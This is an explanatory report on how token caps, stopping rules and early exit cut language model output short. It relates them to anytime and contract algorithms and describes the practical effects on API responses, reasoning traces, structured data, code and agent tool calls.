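# Language model output cut short by compute limits: early stopping, truncation and early exit

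## How a language model's output ends and what can cut it short

A large language model writes its output one small piece, called a token, at a time, and each token takes computation. The people who run these models therefore set limits, most often a maximum number of tokens per output. If the model reaches the limit before it has finished, the text stops there.

Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, can work through a problem in writing before it answers. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave it 1,319 grade-school maths problems, with a limit of 512 tokens for each. Typically, the model was still calculating when it reached the limit, so generation stopped before it gave an answer. Only 37.4% of the outputs ended naturally; the rest used up the limit or came within 5% of it. When the same model was set to answer directly, 99.7% of the outputs ended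 within the 512 tokens, at an average length of 152.

Unfinished outputs are hard to grade. Nie and colleagues searched each one for a boxed result or a phrase such as "Final answer:" and, if they found neither, took the last number in the text, which may be the answer or only a subtotal. They report that accuracy drops below 6% without this extraction. That figure overstates the loss caused by the limit, because more than a third of the outputs finished and 99.0% of those were correct. The strict count must therefore be excluding complete answers as well.

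Token limits can also cut reasoning short in experiments that weren't designed to study truncation. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) turned on written reasoning for several Qwen3 models but kept the token limit from its earlier tests. Scores fell on three of six datasets, and the paper attributes most of the drop to models reaching the limit while still reasoning and giving no answer.

### Tokens, layers and the end token

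A token is a word or a fragment of one. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) uses a toy alphabet to show how byte-pair encoding, the usual method, builds a list of tokens, called a vocabulary. In the string abcababc, the most frequent pair of neighbours is ab. Replacing ab with a new symbol, d, shortens the string to dcddc. The most frequent pair is now dc, and replacing it with e leaves ede. On large amounts of real text, the same procedure gives most common words their own token. Qwen3 has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025).

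Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding program picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It can pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random, weighted by the probabilities (sampling). This is called autoregressive generation because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. In its basic form, it never goes back to revise a token.

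A language model computes each token with a stack of layers, 36 in Qwen3-8B and 64 in Qwen3-32B. Each layer takes a list of numbers for the current position and returns an updated list. The model uses the last layer's list to calculate the probabilities for the next token.

A language model's vocabulary includes an end token, which serves only to end the output. When the decoding program picks this token, generation stops, and the output has come to a natural stop. Baptista and colleagues gave a small Qwen model a puzzle about a man who makes the same road trip in opposite directions on two mornings, and told it to reply with Yes or No. The output was "Yes" followed by the end token.

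At every step, the model assigns a probability to the end token, as it does to every other token. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that this equals the probability that a text beginning with the words so far ends there. The model learns this probability from data and can get it wrong. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compared networks trained with and without an end token, making both write to the correct length. The networks trained with one did worse at lengths outside their training range, and their internal states tracked the length of the output in a way that did not carry over to longer texts. The study tested 2020 networks on three tasks, so the result may not transfer to current models, but it is a reason not to treat a natural stop as proof that the content was complete.

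### Reasoning traces and the two modes

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Traces can be very long even for simple tasks. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on elementary tasks such as sorting a list or finding a mean. Microsoft's Phi-4 used 379 tokens on average and got 78.9% of answers right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model of the same size, used 6,781 tokens and got 69.5% right. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI hides these tokens from the user but bills for them.

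Some models have both a thinking mode, in which they write a trace and then answer, and a non-thinking mode, in which they answer directly. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how a small piece of text switches Qwen3 between the two. In thinking mode, the trace sits between an opening and a closing marker. In non-thinking mode, the software puts both markers into the model's turn before the model starts writing, with nothing between them, and the model has been trained to answer directly after such an empty trace.

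In some models, however, an empty trace is not the same as non-thinking mode. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that also take images and video, compared the two settings. The Qwen3.5 models get the same prompt in both. Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma get an extra line or flag in thinking mode, and they were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with an empty trace than in non-thinking mode.

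The closing marker matters as much as the end token because the answer comes after it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B in thinking mode failing to produce the marker on a non-trivial fraction of prompts. Without a limit, they kept reasoning until they filled the available space, and they scored near zero. The Mellum2 team suspects too little reinforcement learning at the smallest model sizes but has no definite explanation. The team forced every trace to close after 32,000 tokens, a number it calls arbitrary.

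### Why a cap leaves the earlier text unchanged

Write x₁ for the first token of a text, x₂ for the next, and so on up to xₙ. The probability of the whole text is a product with one factor for each token:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The bar means "given", and the user's prompt is treated as given in every factor. Any distribution over sequences can be factorised this way. A model is autoregressive if it computes the factors directly, from left to right.

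Suppose an external token cap stops generation after k tokens, and nothing in the model's input or training mentions the cap. The probability of those k tokens is the product of each token's probability given the input and the tokens before it. None of these probabilities depends on the cap or on any later token.

Without a cap, the probability that the model writes a text beginning with those same k tokens is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that begin with them. At each later step the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so the later factors drop out of the total and the first k remain. (This also works for texts that end before position k, because Baptista and colleagues fill the empty positions with a padding token that has probability one.) The distribution over the first k tokens is therefore the same with or without a cap. Truncated output, meaning output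 that ends because it reached a limit, lacks its end, but the part before the cut is as fluent and as right or wrong as it would have been without the limit.

*S1Arena-MM* samples one trace of up to 2,048 tokens for each question and cuts it after 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, instead of running the model again for each limit. This works because its models get no information about the limit, so a run with that cap would produce the same shortened trace with the same probability.

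The argument has conditions.

- It assumes token-by-token decoding. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts alive and returns the best-scoring one, can prefer one candidate after 500 tokens and a different one after 600, so moving the cap may change the opening words.
- It fails once information about the limit reaches the model. OpenAI offers both kinds of control: a maximum number of output tokens, which only cuts, and an effort setting, which guides how much the model reasons and so changes the text from the start.
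- It concerns probabilities, and two real runs can differ through rounding alone. Nie and colleagues ran 200 competition problems twice with greedy decoding and the same cap, and 29 of them came out right in one run and wrong in the other. They blame numerical differences between hardware.

Long outputs are the ones that get cut short, and harder problems tend to produce longer traces, so truncated outputs are not a representative sample of what the model writes.

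How much a missing end matters depends on what it would have contained. Half a travel itinerary still covers the first days of the trip, but a reasoning model writes its answer after the trace, so a cut before that point leaves no answer. An anytime algorithm avoids this problem because it can return a valid solution whenever it is interrupted. The factorisation does not by itself give a language model this property.

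### Length and depth

The total computation for an output is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the computation spent on each. A system can reduce it by limiting the output's length (the number of tokens) or its depth (the number of layers that run before the model predicts each token).

Depth is easiest to see in looped models, which pass each token through the same block of layers repeatedly. Each pass is called a loop. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) uses mₜ for the number of loops that token t receives, out of a maximum of M. Next-token probabilities can be read out after every loop. A fixed-depth model uses M loops for every token, while an adaptive model chooses mₜ for each token. The Ouro model does this with a learned gate. Early exit means reading out a prediction before all the layers or loops have run.

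The prefix argument does not apply to a cut in depth. Stopping at a smaller mₜ replaces the factor p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) with a different one, and because all later tokens are conditioned on each chosen token, one changed choice can change the rest of the text. A cut in length leaves the original text without its end, while a cut in depth usually leaves a text that still has an end but may differ from the original, with no visible sign of the change.

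Designers can have a model run more loops instead of writing more tokens. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes doing this on hard inputs as the idea behind looped models, and cites Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can apply up to 50 loops. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that extra loops, unlike extra tokens, have the advantage of taking up no room in the model's context. However, *LoopCoder-v2* points out that each loop is another full pass through the block, which adds waiting time, and that standard implementations also store intermediate results for every loop, so memory use grows with the loop count.

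### What brings generation to a stop

Generation can end for three reasons: an outside limit, a stopping rule, or the model's own end token.

Several outside limits can cut a model's output short. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the manual page for a widely used software library, lists separate limits on the number of new tokens and the running time in seconds. Both cut off the text, but where the time limit cuts it depends on the machine's speed. The final limit is the context window, the most text a model can handle at once.

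A stopping rule is a procedure that decides during generation whether the model should stop reasoning and answer. Most stopping rules respond to some signal from the generation itself, so where they cut depends on the content, whereas a cap applies regardless of what the model has written. After either kind of cut, a system may insert the closing marker itself and have the model answer at once. The prefix argument covers the trace up to the cut but not the answer, because the answer is conditioned partly on the inserted marker.

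A language model's output ends naturally when the model generates an end token without outside intervention. A length limit can also cut the output short. OpenAI labels a response that hit the limit as incomplete and warns that this can happen before any visible text appears. The Hugging Face library has an option that forces an end token into the last position when the output reaches its maximum length. With that option on, an end token is no longer evidence that the model ended the output itself.

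The phrase "early stopping" has two older uses that do not refer to unfinished output. In machine learning, it commonly means ending a model's training once its performance on held-out data stops improving. In beam search, it is a setting that determines when the search has enough complete candidates.

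## What anytime algorithms guarantee

The idea of an algorithm that gives an answer whenever someone stops it comes from robot planning. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each object after it emerges from behind the partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the time available changes with the number of objects and the speed of the belt.

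Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" for procedures with three features. A scheduler can suspend and resume them with negligible overhead, it can stop them at any time and get an answer, and the answers improve in a well-behaved way as the running time grows. In their view, the last two features distinguish these algorithms from traditional ones.

In Dean and Boddy's model, a procedure that needs a fixed time to reach a decision returns "do nothing", with a value of zero, until that time is up. Any program could meet the requirement to return some answer in this way, so the useful part of the definition is that answers improve with more time.

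### Performance profiles

A performance profile gives the expected quality of a solution as a function of the computation spent on it. Dean and Boddy distinguish several shapes, where δ is the time spent:

- One-shot: the value is 0 until time τ and a constant afterwards.
- Linear: the value is λδ and grows without limit.
- Linear with a bound: the value is λδ until time τ, then stays at λτ.
- Diminishing returns: the value keeps rising, but the slope never increases.

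A reasoning model under a plain token cap has a one-shot profile on any single question, because it gives no answer until it finishes its trace. Its average accuracy over many questions can still rise gradually as the cap increases. Suppose ten questions need 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 1,000 tokens, and the model answers each correctly if it finishes. Average accuracy then rises by ten percentage points with every 100 tokens, although the model never has a rough answer to any question.

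According to Dean and Boddy, one-shot procedures do well if the available time hardly varies and the designer has tuned the procedure to it, or if a near-optimal answer takes little of the time usually available. They do badly when the time varies a lot. With diminishing returns, a scheduler can also divide time between several problems simply, by giving each small slice to the pending problem whose profile is steepest at that point. A one-shot profile has a slope of zero right up to the jump, so the scheduler can't use its slope to decide when to give the procedure time.

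These guarantees assume a way to measure the quality of a result. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) suggests three measures: certainty (how likely the result is to be correct), accuracy (how close it is to the exact answer) and specificity (how detailed it is, for results that are always correct). Its performance profiles also depend on the quality of the input, because even a good algorithm can't do much with poor input.

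A later survey, Zilberstein's *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996), lists properties that an anytime algorithm should have. *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ranks four of them by necessity. Interruptibility, the most necessary, means that the algorithm can stop at any time and produce an answer. Monotonicity means that quality never falls as computation increases, and consistency means that quality is correlated with computation time. Diminishing returns, the most demanding property, means that the largest improvements come early.

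### A first route, then a better one

Anytime A* has most of these properties. A* is a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. It gives each place n a score f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the distance travelled to reach n and h(n) is an estimate of the distance remaining. It then explores the place with the lowest score next. If h never overestimates, the first route A* returns is the shortest.

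Proving that no better route exists can take a long time. Weighted A* multiplies h, the estimated distance to the goal, by a number w greater than 1, which favours places that seem close to the goal. It usually finds a route sooner, but not always the best one. Anytime weighted A* starts the same way but keeps searching after it finds a route.

Suppose a driver can go through town A, which takes 1 hour to reach and 9 more to the destination, or through town B, which takes 4 hours and then 4 more. The program estimates the remaining time as 2 hours from A and 4 from B. With w = 3, A scores 1 + 6 = 7 and B scores 4 + 12 = 16, so the program explores A first and finds a 10-hour route. Without the weight, B scores 4 + 4 = 8. No route through B can take less than 8 hours, so the 10-hour route is at most 2 hours longer than the shortest route. If the driver has to leave now, the program can return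 the 10-hour route with that bound. Otherwise, it explores B, finds the 8-hour route, and stops because no unexplored place could lead to a shorter one.

A route-planning program's first result is a complete route to the driver's destination. The program can compare routes by their total cost, and it keeps the one with the lowest total cost so far, so its answer never gets worse. Finding the first route takes some time, and if the program is interrupted before then, the driver has no route.

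### Contract algorithms and the cost of converting them

*Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) distinguishes interruptible algorithms, which can be stopped at any time, from contract algorithms. A contract algorithm also gives better results with more time, but it must be told the total time in advance and may return nothing useful if it is stopped sooner. This report uses "anytime algorithm" only for interruptible algorithms.

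Contract algorithms arise naturally when a task has stages. Zilberstein gives the example of an automated repair system that first diagnoses a fault and then works out a treatment. Suppose diagnosis gets x seconds out of t, and the quality of the whole is the sum of the two stages:

Q = (1 − e^(−λ₁x)) + (1 − e^(−λ₂(t−x)))

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best division of the time:

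x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

With λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, diagnosis should get about 1.2 seconds out of 3, or 2.2 out of 6. The system can't decide when to end diagnosis without knowing the total time t, and if it stops during diagnosis, there is no treatment.

Any contract algorithm can nevertheless be made interruptible by running it repeatedly, each time with a longer contract, and on interruption returning the result of the last run that finished. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) credits this method to Russell and Zilberstein.

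Consecutive runs of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens finish at tokens 500, 1,500, 3,500 and 7,500. An interruption just before token 7,500 cuts off the 4,000-token run and leaves the 2,000-token result. With the deadline known in advance, a single run could have used nearly all 7,500 tokens, about 3.75 times the length of the 2,000-token run. Adding an 8,000-token run moves the worst moment for an interruption to just before token 15,500 and raises the ratio to 15,500 / 4,000 = 3.875. For n doublings after the first run, the worst-case ratio is 4 − 2^(1−n), which approaches 4 without reaching it.

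This worst-case figure is the schedule's acceleration ratio. In *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020) define it as the largest possible value of T / ℓ(T), where T is the time of the interruption and ℓ(T) is the length of the longest run completed by then. They also interpret it as how much faster a processor must be for the schedule to do as well as one run on the slower processor with the deadline known in advance. The doubling schedule needs a processor four times as fast.

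Growth factors other than 2 give a worse ratio. If each run is *a* times as long as the one before, the ratio approaches *a*² / (*a* − 1), which equals (*a* − 1) + 1/(*a* − 1) + 2. A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, so the minimum is 4, at *a* = 2. Factors of 3 and 1.5 both give 4.5.

Schedules without a fixed growth factor can't beat 4 either. Write Sᵢ for the total length of the first i runs, and suppose that the ratio never exceeds r. The worst interruption comes just before run i finishes, so Sᵢ ≤ r(Sᵢ₋₁ − Sᵢ₋₂), because the difference in brackets is the length of the last completed run. Let qᵢ = Sᵢ / Sᵢ₋₁ be the growth of the total. Dividing by Sᵢ₋₁ gives

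qᵢ ≤ r(1 − 1/qᵢ₋₁) ≤ (r/4) qᵢ₋₁

where the last step holds because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, here with p = 1/qᵢ₋₁. If r were below 4, each growth factor would be at most a fixed fraction of the one before it, and in the end the factor would drop below 1. The total would then have to shrink, which is impossible. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) attributes the doubling schedule and the proof that it is optimal to separate papers. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules reach the optimum.

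A scheduler can do better if it has a rough idea of the deadline. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein et al., 1999) works out the best sequence of runs when the scheduler has statistical information about the deadline. Angelopoulos and Kamali study the case of a single prediction that may be wrong. If the prediction is 6,000 tokens, the scheduler can shrink the runs above to 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200, so that the last one finishes exactly on time. The ratio is then 1.875 if the prediction is right, but an interruption one token early leaves only the 1,600-token result and brings the ratio back to about 3.75. They therefore aim to finish somewhat earlier, which gives up part of the gain but tolerates small errors in the prediction.

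The factor-of-4 guarantee holds only after the first run has finished. For a language model, that first run could be a short, direct answer in non-thinking mode. The guarantee also compares running times, not the quality of answers, so it is useful only if longer runs give better answers.

### When more computation stops being worth its cost

When nothing interrupts the algorithm, the system has to decide when to stop. Zilberstein calls a scheme passive if it fixes all running times in advance and active if it adjusts them during the run, based on the actual quality of the results and changes in the outside world. A token cap is passive in this sense, and a stopping rule that responds to the trace is active.

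The usual rule is to stop when the expected gain from more computation falls below its cost. Suppose the probability of a right answer after t tokens is 1 − e^(−t/1000), a right answer is worth 1, and each token costs 0.0001. An extra token then adds e^(−t/1000) / 1000 to the expected value. This equals the token's cost at t = 1000 · ln 10, or about 2,300 tokens, where the probability of a right answer is 90%. Continuing to 4,000 tokens would raise that probability to 98%, but the extra 1,700 tokens would cost 0.17 for a gain of 0.08.

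Considering only the next token works here because returns diminish, so if the next token adds less than its penalty, every later token does too. Suppose instead that the model has no answer until token 3,000 and then has the right one. With a penalty of 0.01 per 100 tokens, finishing is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. But the first 100 tokens gain nothing, so a rule based only on the next 100 tokens would stop at the start. The rule is safe in such cases only if it compares stopping now with continuing to every possible later point.

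### Where language models fit

An anytime algorithm stopped early returns a rougher version of the whole solution, whereas a prefix of a text is only part of one. Zilberstein mentions Taylor series as an example of anytime computation. The first four terms of the series for e, 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6, add up to about 2.67, which is already an estimate of the full value (2.718…). By contrast, the first quarter of a proof is not a rough proof of the theorem. Some texts come closer to the anytime pattern, such as a report that opens with its conclusion and then adds detail, but that depends on how the author arranged the text, since writing from left to right doesn't ensure it.

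A language model whose prompt states a token budget resembles a contract algorithm. It can plan for the full budget from the start, but if generation stops sooner, it may not have produced an answer. Unlike a contract algorithm, which finishes on time, the model may also overrun its budget.

Forcing an answer is another way to make reasoning interruptible. If a system can close the reasoning trace at any point and make the model answer, it can stop at any time and needs only the few extra tokens it takes to write the answer. It also avoids the factor of 4, because each further stretch of reasoning continues the same trace instead of starting again. This is a good anytime algorithm only if the forced answers also get better as the trace grows, which has to be measured.

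### Better on average and better on each question

Jazbec and colleagues call a system marginally monotone if its average quality over all inputs never falls with more computation, and conditionally monotone if its quality never falls on any single input. Conditional monotonicity implies marginal monotonicity, but not the reverse. For example, if 15 of 100 answers change from wrong to right between two stopping points and 5 change from right to wrong, accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but the system gets five questions wrong that it would have answered correctly if stopped earlier.

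Jazbec and colleagues tested image classifiers with early exits, which can give a prediction at several depths. In their main example, they ran MSDNet, a network designed to predict well at every exit, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Average accuracy rose at each exit, but for about 25% of the test images, the probability of the correct class fell by at least 50 percentage points between an earlier exit and a later one. On one image, that probability was about 75% at the second exit, near zero by the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and near zero again at the last.

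MSDNet classified 29.2% of the CIFAR-100 images correctly at one exit and incorrectly at a later one. It classified another 12.6% incorrectly at every exit. Of the images it classified correctly at some exit, it therefore got about a third wrong at a later one.

The obvious remedy is to keep the best answer so far, as anytime A* does. A route planner can compare routes by distance or travel time, but a classifier can't check which of its predictions is correct, so Jazbec and colleagues kept the prediction with the highest confidence. They also tried a method that sets negative scores to zero and multiplies each class's scores across all exits so far, so that a class ruled out at one exit generally can't return.

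| Share of test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then wrong at a later exit: original MSDNet | 8.2% | 29.2% | 15.1% |
| Right, then wrong: multiplied scores | 3.8% | 12.8% | 6.5% |
| Right, then wrong: most confident answer kept | 2.2% | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| Wrong at every exit: original MSDNet | 3.6% | 12.6% | 20.4% |
| Wrong at every exit: multiplied scores | 4.6% | 16.4% | 24.1% |
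| Wrong at every exit: most confident answer kept | 5.5% | 18.6% | 25.6% |

Both methods cut the losses by more than half, and neither reduced average accuracy significantly. But part of the improvement came from more images being wrong at every exit. A confident early mistake can persist when a later exit would have corrected it, and an image that is never classified correctly counts as monotone.

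The choice of quality measure also matters. When the scores were multiplied on ImageNet, a larger set with 1,000 classes, the probability of the correct class never dropped by more than 0.01 on any test image, yet the classification of 6.5% of the images still changed from correct to incorrect. This can happen because the probability of a wrong class can overtake that of the correct class even when the latter holds steady or rises.

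These results are for image classifiers from 2023, and the percentages don't measure how often a reasoning model abandons a right answer. But the difference between the two kinds of monotonicity applies to any system. A performance profile is an average, so a rising profile can justify a larger token budget across many questions, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer to a single question will be at least as good at 2,000 tokens as at 1,000.

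## Text, code and tool calls cut off at a token cap

Most developers use a commercial model through an API, which lets their program send prompts and receive outputs. The program sets the token cap in its request. If the cap cuts the output short, the provider normally returns the text generated so far and a field giving the reason it stopped.

### What the provider returns

OpenAI gives the reason "max_output_tokens" both when a response hits the cap and when it fills the context window. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates the two cases. Its *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven reasons, including "end_turn" for a natural stop, "max_tokens" for the cap and "model_context_window_exceeded" for a full window. Google's labels depend on the interface. The *Gemini Interactions API* has the status "incomplete", while Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* has the finish reason "MAX_TOKENS".

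Anthropic counts a truncated response as successful, so a program that checks only for errors will treat an incomplete answer as complete.

An output can be cut short even when its ending is labeled as normal. Developers can choose a stop sequence, a string of characters at which generation ends. Google Cloud uses the same value, "STOP", for a stop sequence and a natural stop, while Anthropic reports stop sequences under their own label. OpenAI suggests "6." as a stop sequence for ending a numbered list after five items. The result looks like a complete list of five, whether or not the model would have gone on. A measurement such as "6.5" could also trigger this stop sequence and end the output by accident.

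The providers also differ in how clearly they explain what counts against the cap. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the cap as a hard limit on reasoning and visible text combined, and OpenAI also counts both. Google implies a shared cap when it advises developers that less thinking leaves more of the total output limit for the answer. But it defines the cap as the maximum number of tokens to include in the response and reports reasoning tokens separately from output tokens, which might suggest that reasoning is exempt.

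| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign that the output hit the cap | Status "incomplete", reason "max_output_tokens" | Stop reason "max_tokens" | Status "incomplete" or finish reason "MAX_TOKENS" |
| Hidden reasoning counts against the cap | Yes | Yes | Implied |
| The user pays for hidden reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developers can turn reasoning off | On some models | On some models | Not from Gemini 3 onwards |

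### Empty responses

With a shared cap, the reasoning trace can use up every token, and the user pays for it without getting any visible text.

Developers have posted examples on the companies' forums. These are user reports, not company statements, but several include the usage record returned with the response. In *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, NeonByteNomad posted a record from Gemini 2.5 Pro with 17,759 prompt tokens, 65,535 reasoning tokens and a total of 83,294. The prompt and reasoning tokens account for the whole total, so none were left for an answer.

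Another user, in *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, asked two Gemini models for a text on the importance of API compliance, with a cap of 100 tokens for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 99 tokens on reasoning and returned an empty string. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash used all 100 on visible text, which broke off at "with emphasis on", just before giving any reasons. Neither output was much use, but the user could see what had gone wrong from the truncated text.

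The more a model reasons, the more likely a token cap is to leave its response blank. In the forum thread *Responses API* (2026), a user ran one prompt on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex five times at each of several settings. With a cap of 400 tokens, none of the five responses was blank at low reasoning effort, two were at medium effort, and all five were at high effort. With a much shorter prompt and a cap of 800, all five responses at high effort were still blank. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, since a true rate of 60% would produce five blanks in a row about 8% of the time. Both caps were also far below the minimum of 25,000 tokens that OpenAI recommends reserving for reasoning and output when developers first try its reasoning models.

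A cap that used to be large enough can become too small without any change to the developer's code. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to running Claude on Amazon's cloud service, warns that Claude Sonnet 5 reasons by default where Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not, so the same request now produces a reasoning trace under the same cap. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* explains that the company's agent software automatically raises the cap for small internal jobs, such as writing a title, so that hidden reasoning can't use up the space for visible text.

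Reasoning may not explain every empty response, though. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a user turned reasoning off, set a cap of 100 tokens, and got an empty string and a bill for 100 reasoning tokens. Without the cap, the same request used no reasoning tokens. The user concluded that the cap made the system ignore the setting. Another user argued that the model had been writing its answer, and that this older OpenAI interface withholds unfinished text and counts it as reasoning. The thread doesn't settle which explanation is right. If the second is right, a cap one token too short loses the entire answer. In *Proposed better handling of `MAX_TOKENS` finishReason*, Gemini 1.5 users reported similar behaviour, having expected shortened text and received none.

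### Why the order of the content matters

When partial text is returned, what is missing depends on the order in which the model wrote it. For example, someone might ask whether they can take ibuprofen for back pain, with the response capped at 32 tokens. For simplicity, each word or number counts as one token and punctuation is ignored. The cut is marked with ‖.

> Most adults can take ibuprofen for back pain. The usual dose is one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day. Taking it with food can reduce stomach upset. ‖ People who take warfarin should avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor advises otherwise, because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding.

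Here is nearly the same answer with the exception first:

> People who take warfarin should avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor advises otherwise, because together they can cause serious bleeding. Most other adults can take ibuprofen for back pain. The usual dose is ‖ one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day. Taking it with food can reduce stomach upset.

Warfarin is a drug that prevents blood clots. A reader who takes it would get a dose but no warning from the first version. Every sentence in that version is correct, but people expect an answer about a medicine to mention any serious danger, so they take the lack of a warning to mean there is no serious danger. The cut also happens to fall at the end of a sentence, so the text looks finished.

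The second version leaves out the dose instead. That matters to most readers, but they can see that the sentence is unfinished and ask again.

For a reader on warfarin, the first version is most dangerous when it is cut off partway through. With no answer, they might ask a pharmacist. After 32 words they seem to have permission to take the drug, and they learn that they should avoid it only after all 51. An anytime algorithm is supposed to prevent this, because its early results are already valid solutions. Legal answers often have the same structure, with a general rule first and the exceptions at the end.

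The example is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often a cut like this leads someone to a bad decision. It does show that checking each sentence for accuracy can't detect the problem.

### Data and code

Truncation is easy to detect in some formats. JSON, a common text format for exchanging data between programs, encloses each object in braces. An object cut off at any point lacks its closing brace, so a standard parser will reject it.

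Suppose a model is copying a patient's allergies from a medical note and the cap cuts it off here:

`{"allergies": ["penicillin", "latex"`

The parser reports an error, and the program can request the output again. Some developers might prefer to repair the text by adding the missing brackets. The record then parses and lists two allergies, even if the note contained a third. A check for required fields would also pass, because the allergies field is present and only an item in it is missing.

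A plain list with one item per line can cause the same trouble without any repair, because it looks complete if the cut comes at the end of a line. One precaution is to have the model write the number of items before the list, so that the program can compare it with the number of items received. The model may miscount, but a mismatch is at least a reason for the program to check the list again.

Program code can fail in either way, depending on the language and the exact position of the cut. This Python function takes money out of an account and reverses the withdrawal if the balance falls below zero:

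```
def withdraw(account, amount):
    account.balance -= amount
    if account.balance < 0:
        account.balance += amount
        raise ValueError("not enough money")
```

A cut after the first or third line leaves a statement with no body, so Python can't run the code. If the cut comes after the second line, the code runs and lets customers withdraw money they don't have. If it comes after the fourth, the code restores the balance but reports no error, so the rest of the program may still pay out the cash. In Java, a function has to end with a closing brace, so the compiler would reject all four versions.

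The cut would also remove any tests written after the function in the same output, and those tests might have shown that the safeguard was missing.

### Tool calls and interrupted agents

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools in a loop. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs. The surrounding program runs the tool and sends back the result, which the model uses to generate its next step.

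A response can hit the cap in the middle of a tool call. In that case, Anthropic tells developers to send the request again with a higher cap, and its sample code checks whether a response that hit the cap ends in a tool call. A program without such a check might run the tool with incomplete inputs. If the call was meant to replace the contents of a file, the program could overwrite the file with only part of the new text.

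A token cap doesn't necessarily limit an agent's total work. In Anthropic's tool loop, each request has its own cap, so the whole task can use many times more tokens than one cap allows. Google has a separate setting for the total tokens in an agent's run. A commenter in the *Responses API* thread says OpenAI's cap covers the entire turn, including several rounds with built-in tools.

A limit on the whole run can stop an agent between two actions that belong together. Suppose an agent has to move a traveller to a later flight. If it cancels the old booking first and then stops, the traveller has no seat. If it books the new flight first and then stops, the traveller has two seats and an extra charge, which is much easier to fix. As with the ibuprofen answer, the kind of failure depends on the order. But an interrupted run, unlike a truncated text, can leave lasting changes such as the cancelled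 booking.

If the agent restarts from the beginning without a record of what it has done, it may book and pay for the new flight a second time.

A program can mistake several intermediate states in Anthropic's interface for finished work. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and by default pauses a request after 10 rounds. The program has to send the paused response back for the model to continue. If the tools ran in a container, an isolated workspace on Anthropic's servers, the program must also send the container's ID. Otherwise the next request starts in a new container, and the files from earlier in the turn are lost.

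A response can also contain a tool call that has not run yet. When Claude calls a web search and one of the developer's own tools at the same time, Anthropic usually returns the response before running the search, so that the developer's tool can run first. No separate label marks this state, so the program has to look for a search call without a matching result.

A similar mix-up can happen with progress messages. OpenAI recommends that developers keep the labels that distinguish these messages from an agent's final answer. If a label is lost, a remark such as "I'll check the test results next" can be mistaken for the final answer.

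### Remedies

The easiest protection is to check the reason for the stop before using the output, but this works only if the API reports the reason correctly. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a developer reports that OpenAI's service cut off responses at 2,048 tokens during reasoning, then sometimes sent a "completed" event and sometimes dropped the connection. A user of Gemini 2.5 Pro reports in *Gemini 2.5 API bug* that the finish reason was missing when the cap fell during reasoning. A careful program therefore treats a missing reason as a sign of truncation, but it can do little about a false "completed" event except check the content.

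If a program shows text to the user as the model writes it, even a correct status comes late. Anthropic sends the stop reason only in an event near the end of the stream, after the user has read most of the answer. Anthropic suggests adding a notice to truncated text. With such a notice, the reader in the ibuprofen example would know that something was missing, but not that it was a warning.

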